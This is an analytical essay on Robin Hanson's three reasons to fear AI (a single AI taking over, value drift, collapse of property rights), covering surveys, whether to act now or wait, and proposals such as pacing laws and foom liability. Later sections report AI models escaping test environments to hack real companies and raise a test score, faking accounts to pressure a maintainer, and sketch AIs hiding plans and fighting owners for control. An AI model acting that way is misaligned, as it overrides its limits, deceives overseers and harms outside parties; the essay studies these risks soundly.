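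Property rights can collapse without foom, however. Hanson describes a "grabby" revolution, in which a coalition of many AIs and their allies takes human assets and most humans are killed or starve. He writes that any coalition that believes it has a temporary majority of force might try this, even without AI. For example, working adults could do it to retirees today.

Hanson also describes a milder revolution in which AIs seize only themselves. He thinks their owners would lose little, since he expects AIs to earn little more than subsistence wages. "Property fails" can therefore mean anything from a modest loss for investors to mass starvation, and only outcomes close to mass starvation are a good reason to make AI risk a priority.

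Value drift can happen without a takeover by one AI or a collapse of property rights. Secure property rights may even contribute to drift, because they protect the gains of whichever owners save most, whatever those owners value. Still, drift and collapse can make each other more likely. A society whose values drift can lose its respect for property, and people who have lost their property are less able to defend the other things they care about.

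Whether the motives stand or fall together depends on why someone rejects one of them:

- If no project can get far ahead of the others, foom fails as a motive, but drift and collapse remain.
- If developers can reliably give AIs good values, foom stops being frightening and most of the case for collapse goes too, since such AIs would not want to rob anyone. Drift through competition or human culture could continue.
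- If AIs would hold back from robbing humans for fear of being robbed next, only collapse becomes less likely, and only in a world with many AIs.

Concern about value drift depends least on the other two motives. Someone can worry about the collapse of property rights without expecting a takeover by one AI, but both concerns assume that AIs will not care enough about people.

In the invented numbers, property fails in 25 of the 100 futures and values are bad in 35. If someone becomes certain that foom is impossible and keeps only the 80 futures without it, in their original proportions, the chance that property fails drops from 25% to about 18%, while the chance of bad values drops only from 35% to about 31%.

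### Why separate probabilities do not add up

Something on Hanson's list happens in 49 of the 100 futures. One AI takes over in 20, values are bad in 35 and property fails in 25. These add up to 80 because 9 futures have all three problems and are counted three times, and another 13 have two and are counted twice. Even 49% overstates the danger, because in 8 of the 49 futures a single AI with good values rules and people keep their property. In the other 41, values are bad or property fails.

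The same mistake is easy to make with real estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous reasons in between. The panel judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Adding those 18 figures gives at least 180%, which is impossible for a probability.

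If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If they overlapped as much as possible, it could be as low as 21.5%, the panel's figure for the largest single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. For instance, a cyberattack by a state rushing to beat its rivals could fall under several risk categories.

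### Risks that the three answers leave out

Hanson's answers barely cover harm that people do with AI. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sort possible catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by who or what causes the harm. The causes include human error, human malice, people who risk everyone's safety for profit, AIs with the wrong goals, and conflicts among several parties. Five risks can be used to check how complete Hanson's list is.

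**A small group could seize power** with AI that does exactly what it is told. This resembles foom if the group's AI surpasses all others, and it resembles collapse if the group takes everyone's property. But the group might win with many ordinary systems, such as a robot army, and might leave private property alone. Turchin and Denkenberger put AI that serves malevolent people in a separate category from AI with the wrong goals. They also list the possibility that someone gains a decisive advantage with narrow AI, which is good at only one kind of task. We think this risk needs a fourth motive, because making AI obedient would reduce the danger from foom but could increase the danger from a coup.

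Concern about a future under such a group is better treated as a fourth motive than as a case of value drift. That future would often have bad values, but so would almost any terrible future in some sense. Stretching value drift to cover them all would leave it with no particular cause to investigate.

Deliberate misuse fits the three motives even less well. If a terrorist used AI to design a disease that killed a billion people, no AI would have taken over, and the survivors might have the same values and would still own their homes. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a computer virus that writes convincing emails to trick people into installing it and adapts itself to many kinds of machine. They argue that such a virus could cause human extinction in a world with billions of fairly autonomous robots, without being generally intelligent.

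War between states can lead to any of Hanson's outcomes. A winner might use one AI to rule the world, or confiscate the losers' property. But war should also be listed as a separate cause of catastrophe, because a nuclear war started over one government's fear of another's lead in AI could destroy both states before either outcome occurred.

AI suffering differs from all of these because the victims are not human. It could happen under today's values if people failed to notice it or did not care, much as many people now ignore the suffering of farm animals. Secure property could make it worse by protecting an owner's right to run a suffering AI. AI suffering counts as value drift only if people today would object to it and later generations do not.

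Hanson's list partly covers gradual disempowerment. It counts as value drift only if whoever gains the influence that people lose has bad values. Someone who thinks humans should govern themselves, no matter how well AIs might govern them, has another reason for concern that is not among the three answers.

Turchin and Denkenberger's much longer classification also has gaps. They limit it to human extinction and the end of civilisation, so it leaves out the distortion of human values and the suffering of simulated minds.

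### What people say they fear

Surveys of these fears are hard to compare because almost none uses Hanson's categories. His own later poll comes closest. In his 2023 essay, he reported polling his 77,000 Twitter followers and finding that foom was the main fear of most who answered. If they had in mind the scenario he then describes, in which the AI's goals change and it kills everyone, they were choosing the last row of the table, where all three outcomes happen at once. Their answers cannot show which of the three worried them.

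Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed specialists in August 2020 and published the results in 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 replies. Respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and then estimate the probability of each of these causes:

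- A single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Several AIs learn in training to seek influence, and humans permanently lose all of theirs.
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence.
- Developments in AI worsen a war between humans.
- Someone misuses AI on purpose.
- Something else happens.

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "something else" it was 20%. Respondents disagreed strongly despite these similar medians. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. Respondents' median rating of their own confidence was low, at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

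In the single-AI scenario, an AI with bad values rapidly improves itself and takes over ("foom"). Most respondents (69%) said they now thought this less likely than they had in their first year in the field. They might have come to doubt a fast takeover or to expect another catastrophe first. The scenario with several influence-seeking AIs could include a collapse of property rights, but its description does not mention property. One of the survey's designers later acknowledged that the scenarios might overlap, and advised readers to treat the results only as signposts.

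Five years later, Saeri and colleagues asked a broader group about nearer dangers. Their 272 experts came from 37 countries and included policy advisers and company risk managers as well as AI researchers. Between September and November 2025, each expert could name the three risks out of 24 that worried them most for the next five years. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%. The leading choices were:

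| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Fewer than a third of the panel chose any given risk as one of their top three concerns. The two most common choices concern what people might do with AI, which Hanson's list mostly leaves out.

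The nearest category to foom is "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI that can deceive people, copy itself or do AI research. But it also covers criminals' use of those abilities, and harm from accidents. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines "power centralisation" to include both a concentration of power and an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert could choose it out of fear of a dictator or dislike of billionaires. "Loss of human agency" includes handing key decisions to AI, which could contribute to value drift, but it also includes people's thinking skills getting worse. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, uses the same categories, so the motives are just as hard to separate there.

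The experts' interest in AI suffering is unknown. Saeri and colleagues asked about AI welfare but left it out of their main figures, because their scale for rating harm did not cover harm to AIs and many experts did not know how to answer. They caution against taking the low ratings for AI welfare to mean that the experts consider the risk unimportant.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 1% chance that, if AI progressed rapidly, an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The estimate rose to 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. With slow progress, the estimates for the same three years were 0.08%, 1% and 2%. These figures are far below the Delphi panel's, mainly because the threshold is much higher. Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths or $100 billion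 in losses as catastrophic, whereas 10% of the world's population is more than 800 million people.

Death tolls are also a poor measure of what Hanson asks about. By that measure, a world that gave up everything people value today would not count as a catastrophe, nor would one in which AIs took all human property but still fed everyone. The institute did ask about one risk not defined by deaths, the spread of authoritarian rule. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progressed rapidly, at least two of today's eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

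The American public worries about human control too. Travis M., in *Study Report*, gives the full results of the October 2025 study in which misinformation ranked first. The 403 participants rated 16 concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The closest matches to the risks discussed above were:

| Risk | Closest concern in the study | Rank out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| People seize power with AI | Authoritarian control | 3 |
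| | Concentration of power | 5 |
| War or misuse | Weaponised drones | 6 |
| Value drift or gradual disempowerment | Ceding more and more control to AIs | 7 |
| Collapse of property rights | None (inequality is the nearest) | 11 |
| Foom | Superintelligence | 13 |
| Suffering of AIs | AI suffering | 16 |

The middle of this ranking is unreliable because the margins of error overlap, but authoritarian control clearly worried people more than superintelligence did. Even the low-ranked concerns all scored above 2 ("somewhat concerned") on average, except AI suffering.

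The study's concept of superintelligence only loosely matches foom. The short definition describes an AI that far surpasses humans and gains the power to shape civilisation, but it does not specify how fast this happens or whether other AIs could stop it. About half of the participants also read a longer description, which combined foom with a human seizure of power by imagining a billion AIs working together and one person using them to control the world. The study described inequality in terms of the profits that owners of AI earn lawfully, so none of its questions measured fear of expropriation.

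People who worried about one danger also tended to worry about the others. All 16 concerns were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48, and a single general factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Hanson's poll could not show this overlap because it let people choose only one fear.

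## Whether to act now or wait

A person can share all these fears and still think it is too early to do much about them. In 2019, in comments under Wei Dai's post and in a September interview with AI Impacts, Hanson agreed that AI would eventually deserve a good deal of effort but thought it was much too early to start.

### The case for waiting

Hanson's first argument for waiting is that people who save now will have more to spend later. At a return of 5% a year, $1 million becomes $1.6 million in ten years, $11 million in fifty and about $130 million in a hundred. The benefit of saving therefore depends heavily on how far away the problem is, and in 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

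People will also know more later. Hanson asked his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war or social media addiction. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and disputes a passage in which he makes the same point about the year 1500. Engineers prepare for failures that have never happened by working from a detailed design, which nobody had for advanced AI. For example, they can work out what a nuclear plant would do if a particular pipe burst because they know where the pipe is.

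Hanson also expected warning signs. Most things that go wrong do so often and on a small scale. Each car crash, for example, kills few people, and engineers can study the wreck. He doubted that AI would bring many large problems that people could solve only by coordinating before they saw any sign of them.

The last step in Hanson's argument for waiting is that help can arrive quickly once the signs appear. He wrote to Wei Dai that solving problems is "mostly a matter of total resources devoted, not time devoted". He thought that even if AI changes fast, waiting makes sense as long as the warning comes early enough for people to move resources to the problem.

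Foom would come without that warning, and Hanson accepted that anyone who expects it should start early. He explained the difference by how lumpy progress is. If all the remaining progress came in one jump, at an unknown date averaging two centuries away, the chance of the jump happening would be 1 in 200 each year, or about 5% over the next decade. If progress instead comes in many small steps and researchers are only halfway there, the chance of finishing within a decade is much smaller.

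He never recommended doing nothing. He thought it was enough for between 10 and 100 people to think about the problem in the abstract, partly so that someone could tell everyone else when it was time to act. His main complaint was that people who think about the future gave so much of their attention to AI risk. He also feared that early alarms would make the public ignore later ones, as he thought had happened with space colonisation. Some of his views were common among the researchers AI Impacts interviewed. According to the Alignment Newsletter, several of them thought sudden jumps were relatively unlikely and were more optimistic about solving the problem in the future.

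### Whether money can replace time

Readers of *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* mostly objected to the last step of its argument. One doubted that any science had advanced a thousand times as fast when given a thousand times the resources. Progress may lag behind resources because the easy ideas are gone, only a few very talented people matter, or researchers in a crowded field fail to find one another's best work. Another reader compared alignment to general relativity, arguing that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein and that fifty Einsteins would not have finished fifty times as fast.

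A third reader guessed that a software project's output equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that formula, ten people working for ten years produce 10 units (10 × log₁₀ 10). Producing the same in one year would take ten billion programmers, more than the number of people alive. But the reader allowed an exception for problems that a small team can solve with one breakthrough. If each team has a 2% chance of success per year, fifty teams have a 64% chance of solving the problem in one year, the same as one team working for fifty years.

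Hanson is right about the second kind of problem but wrong about the first. He granted that "some problems have intrinsic clocks" but thought alignment did not look like one of them. Neither he nor his critics had much evidence, and alignment may well include both kinds of problem.

Wei Dai's own objection was that funders were short of qualified researchers more than of money. He argued that a researcher who stays out of the field today does not create an extra researcher later, and that a funder who saves only adds to a future pool of money that will be just as hard to turn into research. Hanson replied that there was nothing to debate unless somebody could move something between now and later, whether they called it resources or talent. That is true, but Wei Dai's point still holds, because money is much easier to save for later than skill is.

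Hanson also thought it premature to spend money on training people, because in his view people should build up a research field only shortly before they need it. How early to start depends on how long expertise takes to develop. Cole (2026) reports in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* that the economist Anton Korinek switched from financial crises to AI in 2015 and was leading research at Anthropic by 2026. One career is weak evidence, but an economist who waited for the warnings of 2026 would be starting eleven years later than Korinek did.

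The shortage of people may matter less now that AI does part of the research, because a funder can buy computing time instead of hiring. But people would still have to judge whether the results were good, which also takes expertise.

Wei Dai also thought the safest approaches to alignment depended on solving hard philosophical problems, which might take a century. If so, it would be hopeless to start only after a clear warning ten years ahead. Hanson doubted that solving these problems would be much use and preferred to wait until real systems existed, then work on variations of them. Wei Dai asked why people could not do both.

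Recent events in mathematics give Hanson some support. *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) describes the shock among mathematicians after AI tools solved a series of famous open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. How long a problem has gone unsolved is evidently a poor guide to how long it will stay unsolved once tools improve. However, philosophers cannot check a theory of what an AI should value the way mathematicians can check a proof.

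### The cost of starting with unaligned systems

Wei Dai claims that if cheaper unaligned systems come first, aligned ones may never catch up. The gap could keep growing even after aligned systems arrive. The claim conflicts directly with the advice to wait for real systems.

Suppose unaligned systems double in number every year, and aligned ones start from the same number two years later, when they are outnumbered four to one. If aligned systems cost 25% more to run, a dollar buys only 80% as much of their work. If they grow by reinvesting what they earn, they might double every 15 months instead of every 12. Ten years later, the unaligned systems have grown 1,024-fold and the aligned ones 256-fold, so the ratio is sixteen to one. The extra running cost widens the gap every year, and without it the ratio would have stayed at four to one.

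Hanson did not take up this point in the exchange, but his 2022 post on Overcoming Bias suggests an answer. He thought liability insurance could address the danger of other people losing control of their AIs. If owners had to insure against the harm their systems do, and the premium for an unaligned system exceeded 25% of its running cost, an aligned system would be cheaper. This works for harms that a court can trace and an owner can pay for, but works badly for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue or a gradual loss of human influence, which has no obvious culprit.

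Competition can make alignment even harder. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker 2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argues that developers can reduce risk by monitoring their models more closely in training or by delaying when something looks dangerous, but only if they have a lead over their rivals and some market power. If that is right, alignment methods that take little time or money are most valuable before the race gets close, and by late 2026 it was already close.

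### Why someone who doubts foom might still prepare for it first

One reader of Wei Dai's post argued that if the odds of foom are even, today's money should go to the foom case, because ten times as much money would arrive later in the other case. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord make the same argument at more length in a post for the Global Priorities Project. They think that if AI took years or decades to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, society might come to care about safety as much as it does about climate change. This could bring perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work. Researchers would also know much better what kind of system they were dealing with, which could make their work several times as valuable.

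A simple rule makes the choice explicit. Let

- p be the chance of foom,
- a be the value of spending a dollar on preparation now, if foom happens, and
- b be the value of saving that dollar and spending it after the warnings, if foom does not happen.

For simplicity, assume that saved money is worthless in a foom and that preparing for foom is worthless without one. The two choices are then equally good when

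p × a = (1 − p) × b.

Acting now is better if p is above b/(a + b).

Suppose a is 1, a saved dollar doubles before the warnings come, and better knowledge then makes each dollar three times as useful. If nobody else adds money, b is 6. Suppose also that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total funding, so that ten times the funding makes it worth a tenth as much.

| Later funding without foom | b | Break-even chance of foom | Best choice if p is 20% |
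|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 6 | 86% | Wait |
| 10 times as much | 0.6 | 38% | Wait |
| 100 times as much | 0.06 | 6% | Act now |

Someone who puts the probability of foom at 20% gets an expected value of 0.2 from acting now in every row. Waiting is worth 4.8 in the first row but only 0.048 in the last. The better choice changes from waiting to acting now, even though foom is no more likely, because others will pay for the work in the slower case.

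The least certain number is a. Hanson's example of the year 1000 applies fully to foom, because people preparing for it cannot yet see the system they are preparing for. If ignorance makes early work a tenth as useful, the break-even chance in the last row rises from 6% to 38%, and the person who puts the chance at 20% should wait after all.

The rule also treats p as fixed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord warn that publicity about the power of self-improving AI might encourage someone to build it. They therefore suggest assuming a fast takeoff when choosing technical research, but not when choosing a strategy that could change how likely a fast takeoff is.

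Waiting can also leave little time to spend the savings. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano calls a takeoff "slow" if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in a single year. *If slow-takeoff AGI is somewhat likely, don't give now* (2019) advises donors who expect this to invest in AI companies or the wider stock market and give later. One reader replied that such a donor might end up with twice as much money but only a year or two to use it. Another thought the donor's money would probably still be a much smaller share of all spending on influencing AI than if it were given now. The post's author was unconvinced, and in 2021 expressed confidence that the gains would make up for the delay.

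### The case for waiting in December 2026

In the 2019 exchange, Wei Dai quoted Christiano's estimate that human labour had a 15% chance of becoming obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within twenty. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them. He argued that automation had advanced steadily for a century and that, at the same pace, full automation was a long way off. Wei Dai admitted that he knew of no really good argument for expecting general AI within a few decades. Neither side has won, because people still do most jobs and the first ten years are not over. The evidence Hanson said would matter to him is a better test.

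He wanted examples of single innovations that made a system many times better. The evidence on this is mixed, since language models have improved largely through more computing power and data. He also recommended tracking automation job by job. He had found, in American data on about 800 kinds of job, that the predictors of automation had changed little in twenty years and that more automation had almost no effect on wages or employment. When a reader asked for other signs, he named the share of world income spent on computer hardware and software, and the share of useful tasks that computers do.

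Some economists now think that last share could be large in their own profession. Jason Furman used to run the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which had a staff of about 35. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did then. He says the essay contains almost no data, and he treats deciding what the council should do in future as a separate question. Hanson's measure also concerns what employers have automated, which can lag years behind what AI can do.

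Expert opinion has moved further. Hanson told AI Impacts that people with long experience of AI research were the best judges of how much work remained, and that he would be "very surprised" to find one with broad experience who thought the field was almost there. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes a rapid change of mood. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view within two months. But Wiblin also recalls that many experts had moved their forecasts later not long before. Opinions that change this fast deserve some of the suspicion Hanson had of earlier AI booms, though they no longer support his confidence that experts think much work remains.

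The clearest warnings came from security tests. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta confirmed a similar break-in, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google did too, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

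A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute casts doubt on the idea that the incidents were due entirely to the false belief that nothing was real. In July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. Newer Claude models attacked less, the institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026).

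These events fit Hanson's forecast about warning fairly well. The failures were small compared with a catastrophe, they happened in real systems, and researchers could study them in detail. Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, also expected many alignment problems to show up early in weaker systems if takeoff was slow. In a fast takeoff, he thought, the danger would never look much more obvious than it did when he wrote. But the more these events support Hanson's forecast, the weaker the reason to keep waiting, because he advised people to "deal with it" when something visibly goes wrong.

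People still disagree about what went wrong. In Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that AI companies may be producing "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence, and that the right policies depend on which it is. Under either diagnosis, developers have a fault to fix in their existing systems.

In *AI is Acceleration*, from February 2026, Hanson wrote that recent events "haven't actually taught us that much more" about the social impact of AI. He was writing before the security incidents and most of the year's evidence of faster progress. He still has a good case on many of the issues he discusses there. For example, no event of 2026 settled which machines are conscious, or whether people should mind if their successors have different values. But his argument for waiting depends on timing, warnings and the form real systems take,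 and people have learned a lot about all three since 2019.

The financial part of the argument has weakened most. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years, and money saved at 5% for three years grows by 16%, not 130-fold. Saving looks better to those who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without behaving like a separate species. Their view is the closest current one to Hanson's.

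The argument from knowledge has held up better. Developers replace their leading models every few months, so research on today's models may soon be out of date. That is a reason to study each new generation as it arrives, which requires people already in the field.

Hanson's fear that the public would stop listening does not seem to have come true yet. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces a September post in which Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The post had 170 million views, though views measure attention rather than belief. 80,000 Hours, which published Wiblin's account, lists a statement in which more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies call for an international effort on tools to manage the pace of development.

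Attention to AI risk has not yet produced a solution. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whom Smith also quotes, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hanson's claim that resources can replace time will therefore soon be tested.

Waiting too long and acting too soon may not be equally harmful. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little. Hanson fears that restrictions last, and points to seventy years of rules on nuclear power. His objection is much weaker against research, because studying possible harms doesn't stop anyone from building anything. Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, calls all current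 predictions about AI's disruptive effects informed speculation, but wants people to study the possible harms before it is too late to avert them.

### What visible warnings mean for each motive

Someone worried about foom has little to gain by waiting. A break-in by today's models does not show how close any system is to outgrowing the rest of the world. If research keeps accelerating, foom could arrive before a new researcher can be trained, and savings would be worthless afterwards. Someone who still considers foom very unlikely can reasonably leave the problem to a small group, as Hanson proposed.

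Value drift allows more time, at least at first. A school that dislikes its AI tutors can go back to human teachers while it still has some, so watching how the systems behave is useful. The time to act is before such decisions become hard to reverse. Hanson advises people with this fear to try to slow change in general rather than concentrate on AI, and on that view no particular warning about AI matters much. But even Christiano's slow takeoff could include one doubling of the economy in four years and another in the fifth, which would give legislators about one election in which to notice a mistake and correct it.

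To prevent a collapse of property rights, humans need protections in place while courts and police can still enforce them against AIs, because the first successful seizure of human property might encourage others. Hanson's point about knowledge is strong here, since legislators cannot write good rules without knowing what AIs will own and which contracts they will make. They can learn much of this from the first AI agents that handle money, while those agents are still weak. The break-ins of 2026 already matter for this motive, because most financial property now consists of computer records, which owners need to protect from intruders.

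## What each motive would have us do first

An AI capable of foom would probably be built by one of a few companies, so anyone who fears foom has to work through those companies and their regulators. Value drift and the collapse of property rights involve far more people, because schools, employers, investors and legislatures all help decide what AI systems value and what they may own.

### Foom: the leading system and the pace of research

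If one system may outgrow all the others, its developer has to get that system right before it is strong enough to resist correction, and has to keep the model from being stolen. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks leading developers to secure their whole development environment against people inside and outside the company. Anthropic has since found and fixed more than 18,000 security weaknesses in its own systems, many with its models' help, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. It also moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to alignment, security and safeguards, and began moving over 100 more people.

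A company that does this alone may fall behind rivals that don't. For this reason, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers to players in a prisoner's dilemma. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a security test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training and that developers might have to slow down.

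A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which they asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September and called for slower progress straight away (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

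On 30 November he outlined a law to bring this about (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Parekh summarises its five parts:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, with power to block releases and internal training.
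- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees, as bank supervisors do.
- Developers would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.
- Developers could not train or deploy models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period directly slows the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. Suppose each new model doubles the efficiency of AI research, and that research and training take no time. With a 90-day wait, efficiency could double only four times a year, a 16-fold gain. A 60-day wait would allow six doublings, or a 64-fold gain. A 14-day wait would hardly limit growth, because it would allow 26 doublings, or a gain of about 67 million times.

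*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei recommends a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself. If a generation of models takes three months to build, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 15%, and a 90-day wait doubles it. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases because older models could continue the research during the wait. Anthropic would also let the new model do safety and security work from the first day, but the boundary between that work and other research is hard to police. For example, a fix that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better researcher.

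Making every developer wait would also reduce the advantage of a lead. A company four months ahead is 16 times as able as its rival if ability doubles every month, but only 2.5 times as able if each doubling takes three months. But the wait would not slow a rival outside the law's reach. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If they waited 90 days per generation and Chinese developers did not, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations. He therefore wants tighter export controls on China alongside the law.

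Amodei considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the companies to a driver going 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop but offers to slow to 85. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI starts to build its own successors, so a 14-day wait for each would add 84 days. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" in such a close race. Both men can be right, since a delay that is substantial for a company may still be much too short to make an intelligence explosion safe.

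### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that Congress had by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main control | Limits on the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | None |
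| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | None |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, with tests before internal use and before release | The regulator could cap the growth of abilities or of the resources that go into them |

For anyone worried about foom, the most important difference is whether the government can act before a company uses a model internally, because a system that outgrows its rivals in the laboratory never needs a licence for release. Only the SAFE draft clearly covers that case. It would also let the regulator require a minimum of human oversight, in effect allowing it to ban fully automated AI research. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and by then efficiency would have grown eightfold even if it doubled only every six months. The Commerce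 Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders to halt almost at once.

Companies' own proposals have been uneven. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Many campaigners do not want companies to write the rules at all. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others asked Senate leaders in a September letter for government-set standards and compulsory independent audits.

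### Making developers pay for near misses

Hanson thinks foom very unlikely, but he does not want policy to depend on his estimate or anyone else's. In *Foom Liability*, on Overcoming Bias, he looks for a rule that would help a great deal if the risk is high and do little harm if it is low. He starts with strict liability, under which owners pay for the harm their AI does no matter how careful they were. The law already treats people who use dynamite or keep tigers this way, because courts find it hard to say how much care is enough. Owners would also have to carry insurance if the damages might exceed their wealth.

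The amount they owe would rise with the resemblance between the accident and foom:

D = (M + H) × F^N

In this formula, D stands for what the owner must pay and H for the victims' losses. Legislators choose M, which has to be above 0, and F, which has to be above 1. N counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it was acting as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
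- it deceived people on purpose
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property that did not belong to its owners

Suppose M is $10 million and F is 3, and an AI does $2 million of damage. If none of the conditions applies, its owner owes $12 million. If a poorly monitored agent with wide abilities did the damage while stealing another company's data, four conditions apply and the owner owes $972 million. If all eight apply, the owner owes about $79 billion. Because of M, even a near miss that does almost no harm is expensive.

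A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Foom Liability* objected that nobody can sue after human extinction. Hanson answers that for every AI that succeeds in taking over, there should be many that try and fail, for example because their owners catch them hiding their plans. Owners who fear having to pay for a failed attempt will take precautions that also prevent the successful one. This argument is persuasive if AIs are clumsy at first, but it fails if an AI behaves well until it is certain to win, because the courts would then have no failed attempts to punish. Yudkowsky, who disagrees with Hanson about nearly everything else here, said that he could see the rule "actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide.

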